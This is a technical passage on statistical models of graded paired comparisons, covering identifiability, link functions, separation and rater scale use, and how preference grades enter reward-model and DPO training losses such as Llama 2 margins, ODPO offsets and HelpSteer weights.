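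But the students may instead have used a wider tie band for Milan and Barcelona. For a single pair, multiplying the noise by 2.7 has the same effect on the answers as dividing both the utility difference and the band by 2.7. We can separate noise from utility only by assuming that pairs share the same cut-points. Even then, we can estimate each pair's noise only relative to that of a reference pair. With three grades, this model fits any single pair exactly, so one pair can't test it. With seven, a pair supplies six proportions to estimate two unknowns, so a bad fit would show that something is wrong.

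Christensen gives an example in which binary data cannot identify both an effect and a noise scale. Judges placed 18 of 36 wines made without skin contact in the upper part of a bitterness scale, and 27 of 36 made with it. The log-odds are 0 and log 3, or 1.099, so an effect of 1.099s fits the data perfectly for any noise scale s. The software printed an effect of 1.099 and a noise ratio of one, but could not calculate a standard error for either.

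### The link

The model depends on the noise distribution F only through its values at the points a_j − δ. In the ribbon experiment, all of these points lie within 4.34 of the centre, so the experiment provides no evidence about the shape of F beyond that distance. Since several link functions usually fit about equally well, Christensen recommends choosing one that is easy to interpret.

The choice of link matters most for pairs in which one item wins far more often than the other. The table converts win rates into distances under three of the links that Christensen's software offers. The unit is the distance at which the better item wins 75% of the time, which makes the distances comparable across links.

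| Win rate | Logistic noise | Normal noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 318 |

The Cauchy distribution has very heavy tails, so huge errors occur often enough that only an enormous lead can produce a win rate of 99.9%. All three links put the pairs in the same order, but the preference strengths they imply differ by a factor of up to 69. Sampling error is also largest for pairs with such extreme win rates. The bound that Sun and colleagues derive for the error in a score difference has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is the win rate, and this product is 25 times smaller at 99% than at 50%. They recommend comparing responses that are close in quality.

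With enough items, comparisons can measure distances without a known link. If A beats B as often as B beats C, and the noise is the same for both pairs, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to C, whatever the shape of F. A dense set of items would let an analyst mark off equal steps all along the scale, which would fix the utilities up to an origin and a unit. Fang and colleagues cite a 2026 method that leaves the link unspecified. The noise must still be equal, as Thurstone's three handwriting specimens show.

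### Bond and Lang's reversals

Economists have had a similar dispute about happiness surveys, in which people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that such answers almost never determine which of two groups is happier on average.

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody knows the scale of happiness. If we replace each person's happiness t with g(t) and each cut-point a_j with g(a_j), where g is any increasing function, everyone still gives the same answer. But the averages change, and their order may change. Suppose happiness is normal in both groups, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1 in the first, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2 in the second, so the first group is happier on average. If we instead measure happiness as e^t, each group's mean is e^(μ + s²/2), where μ and s are the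 mean and standard deviation of t. This is e^0.70 = 2.01 for the first group and e^0.72 = 2.05 for the second, so the second group is happier on average. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, where the more varied group has more people. If the group with the higher mean also varies more, −e^(−t) can reverse the order by stretching the bottom.

If the variances are equal, the ranking of the means can't be reversed, because one distribution is the other shifted upwards and the higher group stays ahead on every scale. Bond and Lang conclude that standard parametric methods can't rank the means unless the variances are exactly equal. Using transformations they consider plausible, they reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research. Their tests also consistently rejected the assumption that everyone uses the same cut-points.

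Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a reversal needs a particular pattern in the data. In their example, which uses American survey answers from 1973 to 2006, the share of people who were "very happy" fell as income per head rose (a coefficient of −0.054 on the logarithm of income), and so did the share who were "not too happy" (−0.025). Scoring the answers 1, 2 and 3 makes average happiness fall slightly. It would rise if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Even if the upper step were zero, the rise would not be statistically significant (p = 0.13). If income had moved people up at every level of the scale, no set of scores could have produced a reversal.

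Bond and Lang did find significant reversals for the same survey, because their method also lets happiness change within each answer category. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals speculative, since the answers contain no evidence about changes within a category. They also cite evidence that people use answer scales roughly linearly, though less so when there are only three options. In German panel data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all standard demographic variables.

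The reply makes many reversals unlikely, but it doesn't restore identifiability, because the claim that people use scales linearly comes from outside the data. That claim may also not hold for preference grades, since the secretaries' "moderate" band was much wider than their "mild" one.

### How far the argument reaches comparisons

Swapping the items in a graded comparison reverses the grade, so any new scale g must satisfy g(−t) = −g(t). This constraint, which happiness ratings lack, rules out both exponential functions. If the impressions of one chatbot's lead over another, across many prompts, follow a normal curve with a positive mean, a lead of any given size is more common than a deficit of the same size. The average lead therefore stays positive under every permitted g.

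Ranking two chatbots by their average lead over a third is less secure. Suppose the first chatbot's leads have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the second's have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1.5. The function g(t) = (e^t − e^(−t))/2 is a permitted choice because it stretches both ends of the scale equally. Applying it changes the averages to 0.86 and 1.27, which puts the second chatbot ahead.

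Kaiser and Vendrik's condition can also be checked on real grades by taking, for each strength, the number of answers that favour the first item at least that strongly minus the number that favour the second at least that strongly. If no two of these differences have opposite signs, no choice of scores for "mild", "moderate" and "strong" can reverse the sign of the average. Nine of the ten ribbon pairs pass. The exception is ribbons 1 and 5, where the counts are 13 to 13 for at least mild, 11 to 8 for at least moderate, and 3 to 4 for strong. With Scheffé's equal steps, ribbon 1 is slightly ahead, but ribbon 5 would lead if the step from moderate to strong were more than three times the step from mild to moderate.

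Preference data for AI would fail the check when one model often wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of a model that improves spelling but leaves a dangerous medical error. Ordinal grades alone can't determine which model is better in such a case, because the answer depends on how much worse a response graded "much worse" is, and that estimate comes from the link function and the shared cut-points.

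### Rewards for sequences of actions

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what binary comparisons reveal about the reward an agent collects at each move from one state to another. A rater compares two sequences of moves by their return, the sum of their rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

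Suppose a rater compares only complete sequences, and the noise is logistic with a known scale. Let Φ be any function of the state that is zero at the end, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. In the discounted sum, the Φ terms cancel between steps, leaving only −Φ(starting state). If Φ has the same value at every starting state, all the returns change by the same amount, so the probability of each comparison result stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine the reward function except for changes of this kind and arbitrary changes to rewards the agent can never reach.

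For a chatbot that writes one word at a time, the result means that comparisons of whole responses can't show which words account for the score. If raters compare only responses to the same prompt, Φ may have a different value at each starting point, which brings back the free constant c(x).

Comparisons of fragments provide more information. If raters can compare any two fragments, including an empty one with zero reward, the reward of every possible move is identifiable. The empty fragment provides the missing zero point, and the known noise sets the unit.

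As with Thurstone's scales, perfectly consistent raters would reveal only an order. A noiseless rater gives the same ranking to sequences with returns of 1, 2 and 3 as to sequences with returns of 1, 2 and 10. A rater with standard logistic noise prefers the third sequence to the second 73% of the time in the first set and 99.97% of the time in the other. Skalse and colleagues stress that recovering distances this way relies heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal distances. Raters could also supply distances by choosing between gambles, such as a certain mediocre result and a coin toss between a good one and a bad one. If their choices maximise expected return, the comparisons determine returns up to an origin and a unit, even without noise.

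Whether the distances between scores matter depends on how the developer uses them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to get only the order right, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same optimum. This holds when a system generates several responses to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, but not for RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For example, if the starting model gives three responses equal probability and the penalty weight β is 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the best response a probability of 67% in the optimal policy, while scores of 0, 1 and 10 give it 99.98%.

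### Separation

The fitted noise can vanish even when raters are inconsistent. Suppose some set of utilities and cut-points places every δ strictly inside the slot for the grade the rater gave. If δ = 2 and the slot runs from 1 to 3, the observed grade has a probability of 46%. Multiplying all the utilities and cut-points by 3, with the noise left at 1, raises this to 91%, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 99.99%. The probability of every other observed grade rises too, so the likelihood keeps increasing and no finite estimates maximise it. Statisticians call this separation. The data still determine the order of the utilities and cut-points, but there is no noise left to serve as a unit of measurement.

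Separation is harder to reach with seven grades than with two, because each δ must fall in the right interval, not just on the right side of zero. Separation is unavoidable on any scale when there is one comparison per pair and every response has a free utility. A sufficiently flexible reward model can come close to this situation, and a 2026 theorem covers the case where the model also learns its cut-points.

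Estimates can become infinite even when the model doesn't fit every answer perfectly. Christensen shows this by merging the three middle grades of the wine ratings. Of the 36 ratings for cold-crushed wines, 5 were in the lowest grade, 31 in the middle and none in the highest. For warm-crushed wines, the counts were 0, 29 and 7. The software reported a temperature effect of 21.89 and an upper cut-point of 23.31, but both were still growing when it stopped at an arbitrary point. The difference between them, 1.42, is meaningful because it is the log of 29/7 and reproduces the split among the warm wines. Raising both estimates by the same amount keeps that split and makes the two outcomes that never occurred less likely.

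In *Improved estimation in cumulative link models*, Kosmidis (2012) let the temperature effect differ at each cut-point of the original five-grade scale. The software correctly reported convergence, and gave one effect as 26.55 with a standard error of 193,125.63. The usual test divides the estimate by its standard error, which here gives practically zero. This result is misleading because the standard error grows much faster than the estimate, so the ratio goes to zero whether or not the effect is real. The likelihood stays finite, so comparing the likelihoods of models with and without the effect is a better guide, though Christensen warns against taking the resulting p-value at face value.

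In the 1980s, statisticians worked out when such estimates occur. Kosmidis cites Albert and Anderson for the conditions in logistic models with several unordered categories, and Haberman for conditions that guarantee finite estimates in cumulative link models. Pratt showed in 1981 that, for the usual links, two neighbouring cut-points receive the same estimate exactly when nobody uses the grade between them. If nobody uses the top grade, the estimate of its cut-point goes to infinity. In both cases, the fitted model gives the unused grade a probability of zero.

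One remedy is a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared parameters from the log-likelihood and keeps the estimates finite. Kosmidis considers it ad hoc. The result depends on how the analyst chooses the size of the penalty and how they write the model. For example, penalising each utility's distance from zero gives a different answer from penalising the differences between utilities. A prior distribution works in much the same way. According to Fang and colleagues, the most probable utilities under a prior are a penalised maximum-likelihood estimate.

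Kosmidis recommends a method that David Firth proposed in 1993, which adjusts the likelihood equations to remove the largest part of the estimate's bias. In cumulative link models, this means adding small amounts, which depend on the current estimates, to the observed counts and refitting until the estimates settle. The estimates were finite in every case he examined, and with large samples they behave like ordinary maximum-likelihood estimates. For a single pair with binary answers and logistic noise, the method adds half a win to each side. An item that wins all 30 comparisons then leads by log(30.5/0.5) = 4.1 instead of infinity, and one that wins all 3 leads by log(3.5/0.5) = 1.9. These figures don't measure strength in the way that London's lead over Paris does, because the raters never disagreed and the size of the lead therefore depends on the number of comparisons and on the adjustment.

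## Raters who use the scale differently

Most graded data come from people who judge several pairs each, and one person's answers are seldom independent. In 1989 Agresti asked 53 graduate students to compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs on a five-grade scale. A test of whether the students liked the three colas equally gives a statistic of 7.79 on two degrees of freedom if all 159 answers are treated as independent. Chance would match or exceed that value about 2% of the time. Allowing for three answers from each student reduces the statistic to 3.41, which chance would match or exceed 18% of the time, so the difference is no longer significant.

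The correction treats each student's three answers as a unit. With five grades, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible combinations. Agresti estimated the probabilities of these combinations that best explained the data, requiring only that the adjacent-categories model hold for each pair of colas. This lets the three answers depend on one another in any way. For the ten pairs of typewriter ribbons, the same method would need a table of 7¹⁰ cells, about 282 million.

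The standard errors hardly changed with the correction. Coke's estimated lead over Classic Coke fell from 0.258 to 0.182, while its standard error went from 0.095 to 0.092. Agresti notes that the two methods can give different estimates when some counts are small or the model fits badly, so the drop from 7.79 to 3.41 doesn't isolate the effect of dependence.

Suppose a student's impressions of the three colas stay the same throughout the session. Then the difference between Coke and Classic Coke equals the difference between Coke and Pepsi minus the difference between Classic Coke and Pepsi, so the third tasting adds no information. An analyst who treated the three differences as independent would underestimate the uncertainty, even if they could see the impressions directly. The correct standard error for each lead is 22% larger than the one they would calculate.

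At the other extreme, each tasting might produce entirely new impressions, so the three answers would be independent. Cattelan describes a Thurstonian model from 1989 that covers the cases in between by giving each person lasting impressions of the items plus a separate error for each pair. Böckenholt and Dillon (1997), in *Modeling Within-Subject Dependencies in Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, also link the dependence between a person's answers to how consistent that person is. Under certain conditions, their graded models reduce to models of rankings.

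### Personal cut-points

People also differ in how readily they give strong ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of visual appeal, the share of extreme scores on a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another. When the raters compared two items instead, each rater's share of ties still ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

Böckenholt and Dillon proposed a way to read such habits from the cut-points. According to Cattelan, they noted that people may use only some of the available grades. With normal noise and cut-points τ₁, τ₂ and so on, the quantity

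Φ(τ_h) − Φ(τ_(h−1))

is the probability that a rater gives grade h when the two items are equal. It therefore measures the pull of the grade itself, apart from any real difference. The normal cut-points for the ribbons, ±0.22, ±0.49 and ±1.38, give "no preference" a 17% chance between equal ribbons. In each direction, "mild" has a 10% chance, "moderate" 23% and "strong" 8%.

Those figures describe the secretaries as a group, but individuals can use the scale differently. For example, two raters with the same utilities and the same logistic noise might choose among "much worse", "worse", "better" and "much better". Both switch from "worse" to "better" at zero, but the first says "much better" when the impression exceeds 1, and the second only when it exceeds 3. The table shows their answers to a pair with δ = 2, and the result of fitting one ordered logit to equal numbers of answers from both.

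| Grade | First rater, cut-point 1 | Second rater, cut-point 3 | Average of the two | Pooled ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | 4.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Worse | 7.2% | 11.3% | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| Better | 15.0% | 61.2% | 38.1% | 37.1% |
| Much better | 73.1% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

The pooled model estimates a cut-point of 1.92 and a utility difference of 1.93. Its estimate of the difference is nearly right and it reproduces the average answers well, so a test of fit would need a large sample to reveal a problem. But the model describes neither rater, because it predicts that each will answer "much better" half the time, when one does so 73% of the time and the other 27%.

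The error is worse when the raters see different pairs, as they usually do in AI preference data. Suppose the analyst applies the pooled cut-point of 1.92 to two new pairs, both with δ = 2. The first rater grades one pair many times, and the second rater grades the other. The estimated differences are 2.8 and 1.3, so one seems more than twice as large as the other, whereas binary choices would have put both at 2.

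Sharing cut-points across raters also makes the pooled model overstate how quickly use of the top grade rises with δ. For equal items, the two raters together choose "much better" 15.8% of the time, while the model predicts 12.8%. At δ = 4, they choose it 84.2% of the time, while the model predicts 88.9%. Their combined use of the grade rises more gradually because their cut-points differ.

### Latent classes and random cut-points

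If the analyst knows who gave each answer, one remedy is to sort raters into latent classes, groups whose membership the model infers from the answers. Each class k has its own cut-points, and its own utilities if necessary, and makes up a share p_k of the raters. The probability of all of one rater's grades is

Σ_k p_k × P_k(first grade) × P_k(second grade) × …

Suppose half of the raters resemble the first rater above and half resemble the second, and a new rater judges three pairs of equal items. On such pairs, raters like the first give an extreme grade, in either direction, 54% of the time, while raters like the second do so 9.5% of the time. After one extreme grade, the new rater is 5.7 times as likely to resemble the first rater as the second. After three in a row, the new rater is 182 times as likely to resemble the first.

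Multiplying the probabilities assumes that a rater's answers are independent once the class is known. Böckenholt and Dillon object to this assumption for paired comparisons, because the same person evaluates the same items in different pairs. Someone who dislikes Pepsi will grade it down both times it appears. If the model doesn't account for this dependence between answers, fitting it may produce a spurious extra class.

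Classes also suit a population that falls into a few types, but the use of strong words probably varies more gradually. Random cut-points allow for this. Each rater's cut-points come from a distribution across people, and the model estimates its centre and spread. Cattelan describes a 2001 version in which raters share utilities but have different cut-points, which depend partly on personal characteristics and partly on chance. A rater's age, for example, can affect how far apart the items must seem before the rater says "much better", even though it affects δ only if it changes the appeal of one item relative to another.

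When each person gives only a few answers, a model with random cut-points pulls the individual estimates towards the group average. This reduces the risk of mistaking a few chance grades for a lasting habit, but it also makes unusual raters look more typical than they are.

### Strong feelings and strong words

A rater who often says "much better" may see larger differences than other people do, or may have a lower cut-point for the phrase. The frequency of that grade on one pair isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but other answers can be. The table compares the first rater with someone whose utilities are twice as large relative to the noise and who reserves "much better" for impressions above 3.

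| Rater | Says "much better" on the pair above | Picks the better item | Gives an extreme grade to two equal items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong words (δ = 2, cut-point 1) | 73% | 88% | 54% |
| Strong feelings (δ = 4, cut-point 3) | 73% | 98% | 9% |

The rater who uses strong words gives extreme grades even when the items are equally good, and picks the worse item more often. To distinguish the two raters, an analyst needs several answers from each, a mix of close pairs and pairs with a clear winner, and some pairs that other raters have also judged. If tastes differ as well, the analyst needs more data, because someone with unusual but stable tastes can otherwise look careless.

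Even with unlimited answers of this kind, we can measure how strongly a rater feels only relative to the rater's own noise. If a rater cared ten times as much about everything and their impressions also fluctuated ten times as much, we could not distinguish them from everyone else.

Repeating pairs helps to measure a rater's noise, but the result depends on how consistency is judged. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that on a five-point scale a change of one point between repeats is consistent and a change of three or more is inconsistent. Applied to the four grades here, that rule would penalise raters who use strong grades more readily. When the two items are equally good, the first rater would move from one end of the scale to the other in 14% of repeats and the second in 0.4%, though their noise is identical. Both would change sides half the time. Counting only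 changes of side avoids this bias but ignores the grades.

### What the HelpSteer filters do to agreement

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), which preceded the HelpSteer3 data, shows how one developer handled these differences. Three to five people judged most pairs of AI responses. Each rater first scored the two responses separately, then chose one of six preference grades or said that neither response was valid. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers.

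They numbered the grades from −3 to 3 without a zero and, as in HelpSteer3, combined the three closest grades for each pair. They discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For instance, the three closest of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. The researchers also dropped from training the 22% of remaining pairs whose grades averaged to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

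Under these rules, a combined grade of zero requires raters on opposite sides, and the two-point limit means that one side said "slightly better" and the other "slightly worse". In all the other retained pairs, which make up 78% of the total retained, the raters whose grades counted agreed on the direction. This percentage applies only after filtering and would be lower for the original answers.

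It is harder to tell whether raters agree on strength. If three people grade a pair "slightly better", "better" and "much better", their grades pass the filter and become a plain "better", whether they saw different things or used different words for the same thing. Wang and colleagues measure agreement with the quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares the average squared disagreement with what chance would produce. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw grades. Keeping the closest three grades and removing the widely spread pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878, which the researchers call strong.

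Most of that rise could come from the filter itself. If three raters chose among the six grades at random, 28% of their pairs would still pass the two-point limit. With the grades scored from −3 to 3, those pairs would have a weighted kappa of 0.83, or 0.86 after dropping the zeros. The filtered figures are therefore very weak evidence about the raters. The raw figure of 0.489 and the 90% of pairs that passed the filter are better evidence that the real raters were not guessing.

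The same caution applies to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which Wang and colleagues used the same filtering and report a weighted kappa of 0.890. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, many of them with a relevant degree, programming experience or fluency in a particular language. The researchers credit the high kappa to recruitment, quality control and filtering together, but give no raw figure that would separate the three.

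The combined grades also differ between parts of the dataset, which could reflect differences in how raters used the scale. The most common results lie near "better" and "worse" on general, scientific and programming prompts, but cluster around zero on multilingual prompts. Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three groups, and another company, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, because they came from an older collection called ShareGPT, and easy prompts leave less room for one response to be much better.

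Neither explanation is enough on its own. The programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet they drew strong grades. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, but their combined grades cluster around zero. If both companies' raters judged some of the same pairs, the real differences between responses would be the same for both groups, which would help settle the question.

HelpSteer2-Preference compares its grades with the difference between the two responses' separate helpfulness scores. The correlation is 0.90, and 93% of the "much better" or "much worse" results go with a gap of three or four points out of a possible four. This shows that the words have a fairly regular meaning on average, but not that different raters mean the same thing by them. The same people gave both kinds of answer, one after the other, and someone who favours strong words may also favour extreme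 scores.

### Rater models for AI data

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a model with separate cut-points or noise levels for each rater to graded comparisons of AI responses. Afsharrad and colleagues learn cut-points from such data, but they use one set for all raters. The closest work is on scores for single responses.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. The raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The model is a version of the adjacent-categories model:

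log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = q − d − v − t_k.

Here q is the quality of the summary, d is the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension being rated, v is the rater's severity, and t_k is that rater's own cut-point between neighbouring scores. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also strongly favoured the middle of the scale.

Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the summarising systems. On raw averages, a model called T5 ranked first among the automatic systems. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present this result as a proof of concept. They fitted the statistical model to each system separately because the version that included all of them had identification problems. Each fit has its own zero point and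 unit, so the new ranking depends partly on the conventions that set them.

Other recent models allow less variation between raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives each rater of summaries, human or AI, their own severity, but all raters share the same spacing between scores. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines binary choices with ordinal scores and gives each judge a separate severity for the scores. For a mental-health dataset, *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) gives each clinician an offset and a slope. It turns the clinicians' scores for possible answers into comparisons, but it counts any higher score as a preference and so discards the size of the gap.

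A rater's severity matters less for comparisons than for single scores, because it lowers both responses' scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The rater's tendency to stretch or compress differences still affects comparisons.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives a rough idea of how much each habit contributes. He used a reward model to predict the 0–100 scores that 1,394 people gave to AI responses, then fitted an offset and a slope for each person and pulled both towards the group average. The typical prediction error fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.6%). Offsets alone reduced it by 7.5% and slopes alone by 0.7%. If these proportions carried over to comparisons, where offsets cancel, most of the benefit would disappear.

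Raj's one test on ordinal preferences, using the MultiPref dataset, fits that expectation. The error fell by only 0.47%, although his formula had predicted 18%. He attributes the gap to the method's assumption of normally distributed effects, which suits continuous scores better than a few ordered grades. A model with personal cut-points might do better on such grades, so the result is better evidence about offsets and slopes than about individual scale use.

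Adjusting for individual raters also has a limited effect on which response wins. As long as a person's slope is positive, changing it rescales the scores without reordering them. In Raj's main test, the reward model's accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. Cut-points could matter more if developers used them during training, because they would change which pairs affect the reward model most. Nobody has measured that effect on graded comparisons.

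HelpSteer3 probably contains enough judgements to try estimating how each rater uses the scale. With three to five raters for each of its 40,476 pairs, the average rater supplied 19 to 32 of the judgements behind the published grades. That is few for estimating a full set of cut-points, but it may be enough for one number per rater, such as the spacing of the cut-points, if the model pulls the estimates towards the average. The analyst would also need to know which judgements came from the same person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets do not reliably include that information.

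## 2020 to 2024: Margins, weights and soft labels set by hand

Developers collected graded comparisons of language model outputs before they used the grades in training. In 2020, OpenAI's raters compared summaries on a nine-point scale. Two years later, as Lambert notes, Anthropic collected comparisons for an early version of Claude on an eight-point scale. Both companies trained their reward models only on which response raters preferred. Between July 2023 and October 2024, researchers at Meta, ETH Zurich, Apple and Nvidia published ways to include the grade in the training loss.

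These methods all alter the same loss, −log σ(d), where d = r_w − r_l is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The size of the loss's slope, σ(−d), determines how strongly a pair affects the scores, and it never reaches zero.

### A margin inside the loss

For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), raters wrote a prompt, compared two responses from different versions of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. Its reward model subtracted a margin m, which depended on the grade, from the lead:

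−log σ(d − m).

The researchers tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness data. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each reward model ranked the same way the raters did.

| Margins, from the strongest grade to the weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
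| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The larger margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowered it by 0.2 on the closest. Neither set of margins raised overall accuracy by more than half a point. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches. Even if all 14,000 had concerned helpfulness, each overall accuracy figure would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing the models on the same pairs makes the comparison between them more precise than that, but the gain in accuracy is still small.

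Differentiating the loss gives a push of σ(m − d), which is the curve for a pair without a margin, shifted right by m. If the preferred response already leads by 2, the push is 0.12 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 3. The push is still 0.5 when the lead equals the margin, so the margin is not a target at which training stops separating the scores. If every rater agrees about a pair, the loss keeps falling however far apart the scores move.

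The formula can be partly interpreted in terms of cut-points. In an ordered logit, σ(d − m) is the probability that the rater's impression exceeds a cut-point at m. For the top grade, the margin loss therefore matches the ordered logit exactly, with the last cut-point fixed at 3. For "better", an ordered logit would place the impression between 2 and 3, but the margin loss only requires it to exceed 2, so it ignores that the rater did not choose "significantly better". The formula also isn't a probability model of the whole scale, because for two equal responses its values for the eight possible answers add up to 1.87 instead of 1.

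Margins also inflate the scores. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, 20% prefer B, and all of their answers carry the same margin. The scores settle where the two sides push equally hard:

0.8 σ(m − d) = 0.2 σ(m + d).

A's lead is 1.39 without a margin, 2.15 with a margin of 1 and 4.10 with a margin of 3. The lead grows by a larger factor in close contests, where the two scores should be close together. A split of 55 to 45 gives a lead of 0.20 without a margin and 1.55 with a margin of 3.

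This may explain why Meta's researchers saw the reward scores on the test set split into a high cluster and a low one when they used margins, and split more sharply when the margins were larger. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift in scores. Larger score differences also weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### An offset in direct preference optimization

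Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, applied the same idea to DPO and called the result ODPO. With DPO's β log(π/π_ref) as the score of each response, the loss is −log σ(d − Δ), with an offset

Δ = α log(s_w − s_l),

where s_w and s_l are quality scores for the two responses, from a classifier or from human raters, and α is usually 1.

The logarithm matters more than it may seem to. If w is the gap between the quality scores and α is 1, then

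σ(d − log w) = 1/(1 + w e^(−d)).

This is Rao and Kupper's formula for a win, with the gap w in place of their tie constant θ. Unlike θ, w can be smaller than 1, which makes the offset negative. At equal scores the push is w/(1 + w), so a gap of 1 gives 0.5, as in ordinary DPO. A gap of 2 gives 0.67, and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.09.

In their first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews. A classifier scored negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews of the same kind therefore differed by at most 0.5, giving an offset of −0.69 or lower, while a positive and a negative review had an offset between 0 and 0.69. Much of the method's effect in this experiment probably came from training the model less strongly on close pairs, rather than requiring a larger lead on clear ones.

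The researchers trained each method with 14 values of β and two random seeds, and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both positive sentiment and closeness to the starting model. All of these runs came from ODPO with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% did with 7,500. In a second experiment, on toxic language, all of the unbeaten runs came from ODPO with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, and 57% did with 10,000. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half, while DPO barely reduced it. The differences are large, but the same reward set ODPO's offsets and measured success, so ODPO's training used information about the test that DPO's did not.

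The third experiment used human judgements. OpenAI's raters had scored individual summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7, and the offset was the logarithm of the gap between two scores, ranging from 0 for a one-point gap to 1.79 for a six-point gap. GPT-4 compared the summaries from the two trained models on 100 posts. At five settings of the randomness in generation, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from 50%. This is the weakest result of the three experiments, although the setup is the closest to training on human grades.

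Amini and colleagues also varied the formula. On film reviews, the plain gap between the two scores and the difference between their logarithms both beat DPO as well, but the logarithm of the gap reached high rewards with less drift. Raising α from 0 to 1 tended to increase both reward and drift, so α partly controls the same trade-off as β.

### A weight in front of the loss

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia moved the grade outside the logarithm:

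−m log σ(d),

with m equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The push is m σ(−d), so a "much better" pair counts exactly as if the dataset contained it three times. Only the ratios of the weights affect the best-fitting scores. Multiplying every weight by 3 leaves those scores unchanged, while multiplying every margin by 3 does not.

The weight treats one "much better" as equivalent to three votes of "slightly better". Nvidia told raters to use "slightly better" only when the responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well, and "much better" when, for example, only one was correct. A factual error therefore counts as much in training as three differences in formatting. The instructions don't imply that the ratio should be 3 rather than 2 or 10.

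With either weights or margins, if the labels agree, the loss keeps pushing the two scores apart however large the gap becomes. With a margin, the size of a pair's gradient with respect to that gap never exceeds 1, while with a weight of 3 it can reach almost 3 when the scores are in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each one on the same 6,766 pairs. The margins were also 1, 2 and 3. RewardBench, the first test in the table, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The other tests use an AI judge to assess chatbots trained with the DPO version of each loss.

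| Test | Plain loss | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, new reward model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| RewardBench, starting from a model trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.66 | 8.58 | 8.74 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| Arena Hard | 52.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 |

The weighted loss did best on RewardBench both times, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. With 2,985 prompts, sampling error alone is about half a point per score. The researchers also tried three learning rates and reported the saved version of each model that scored highest on RewardBench itself, which adds some luck to every figure. For the new reward models, the weight raised accuracy on hard chat prompts from 80.3% to 83.5% and on safety prompts from 90.5% to 93.2%, but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 96.0%.

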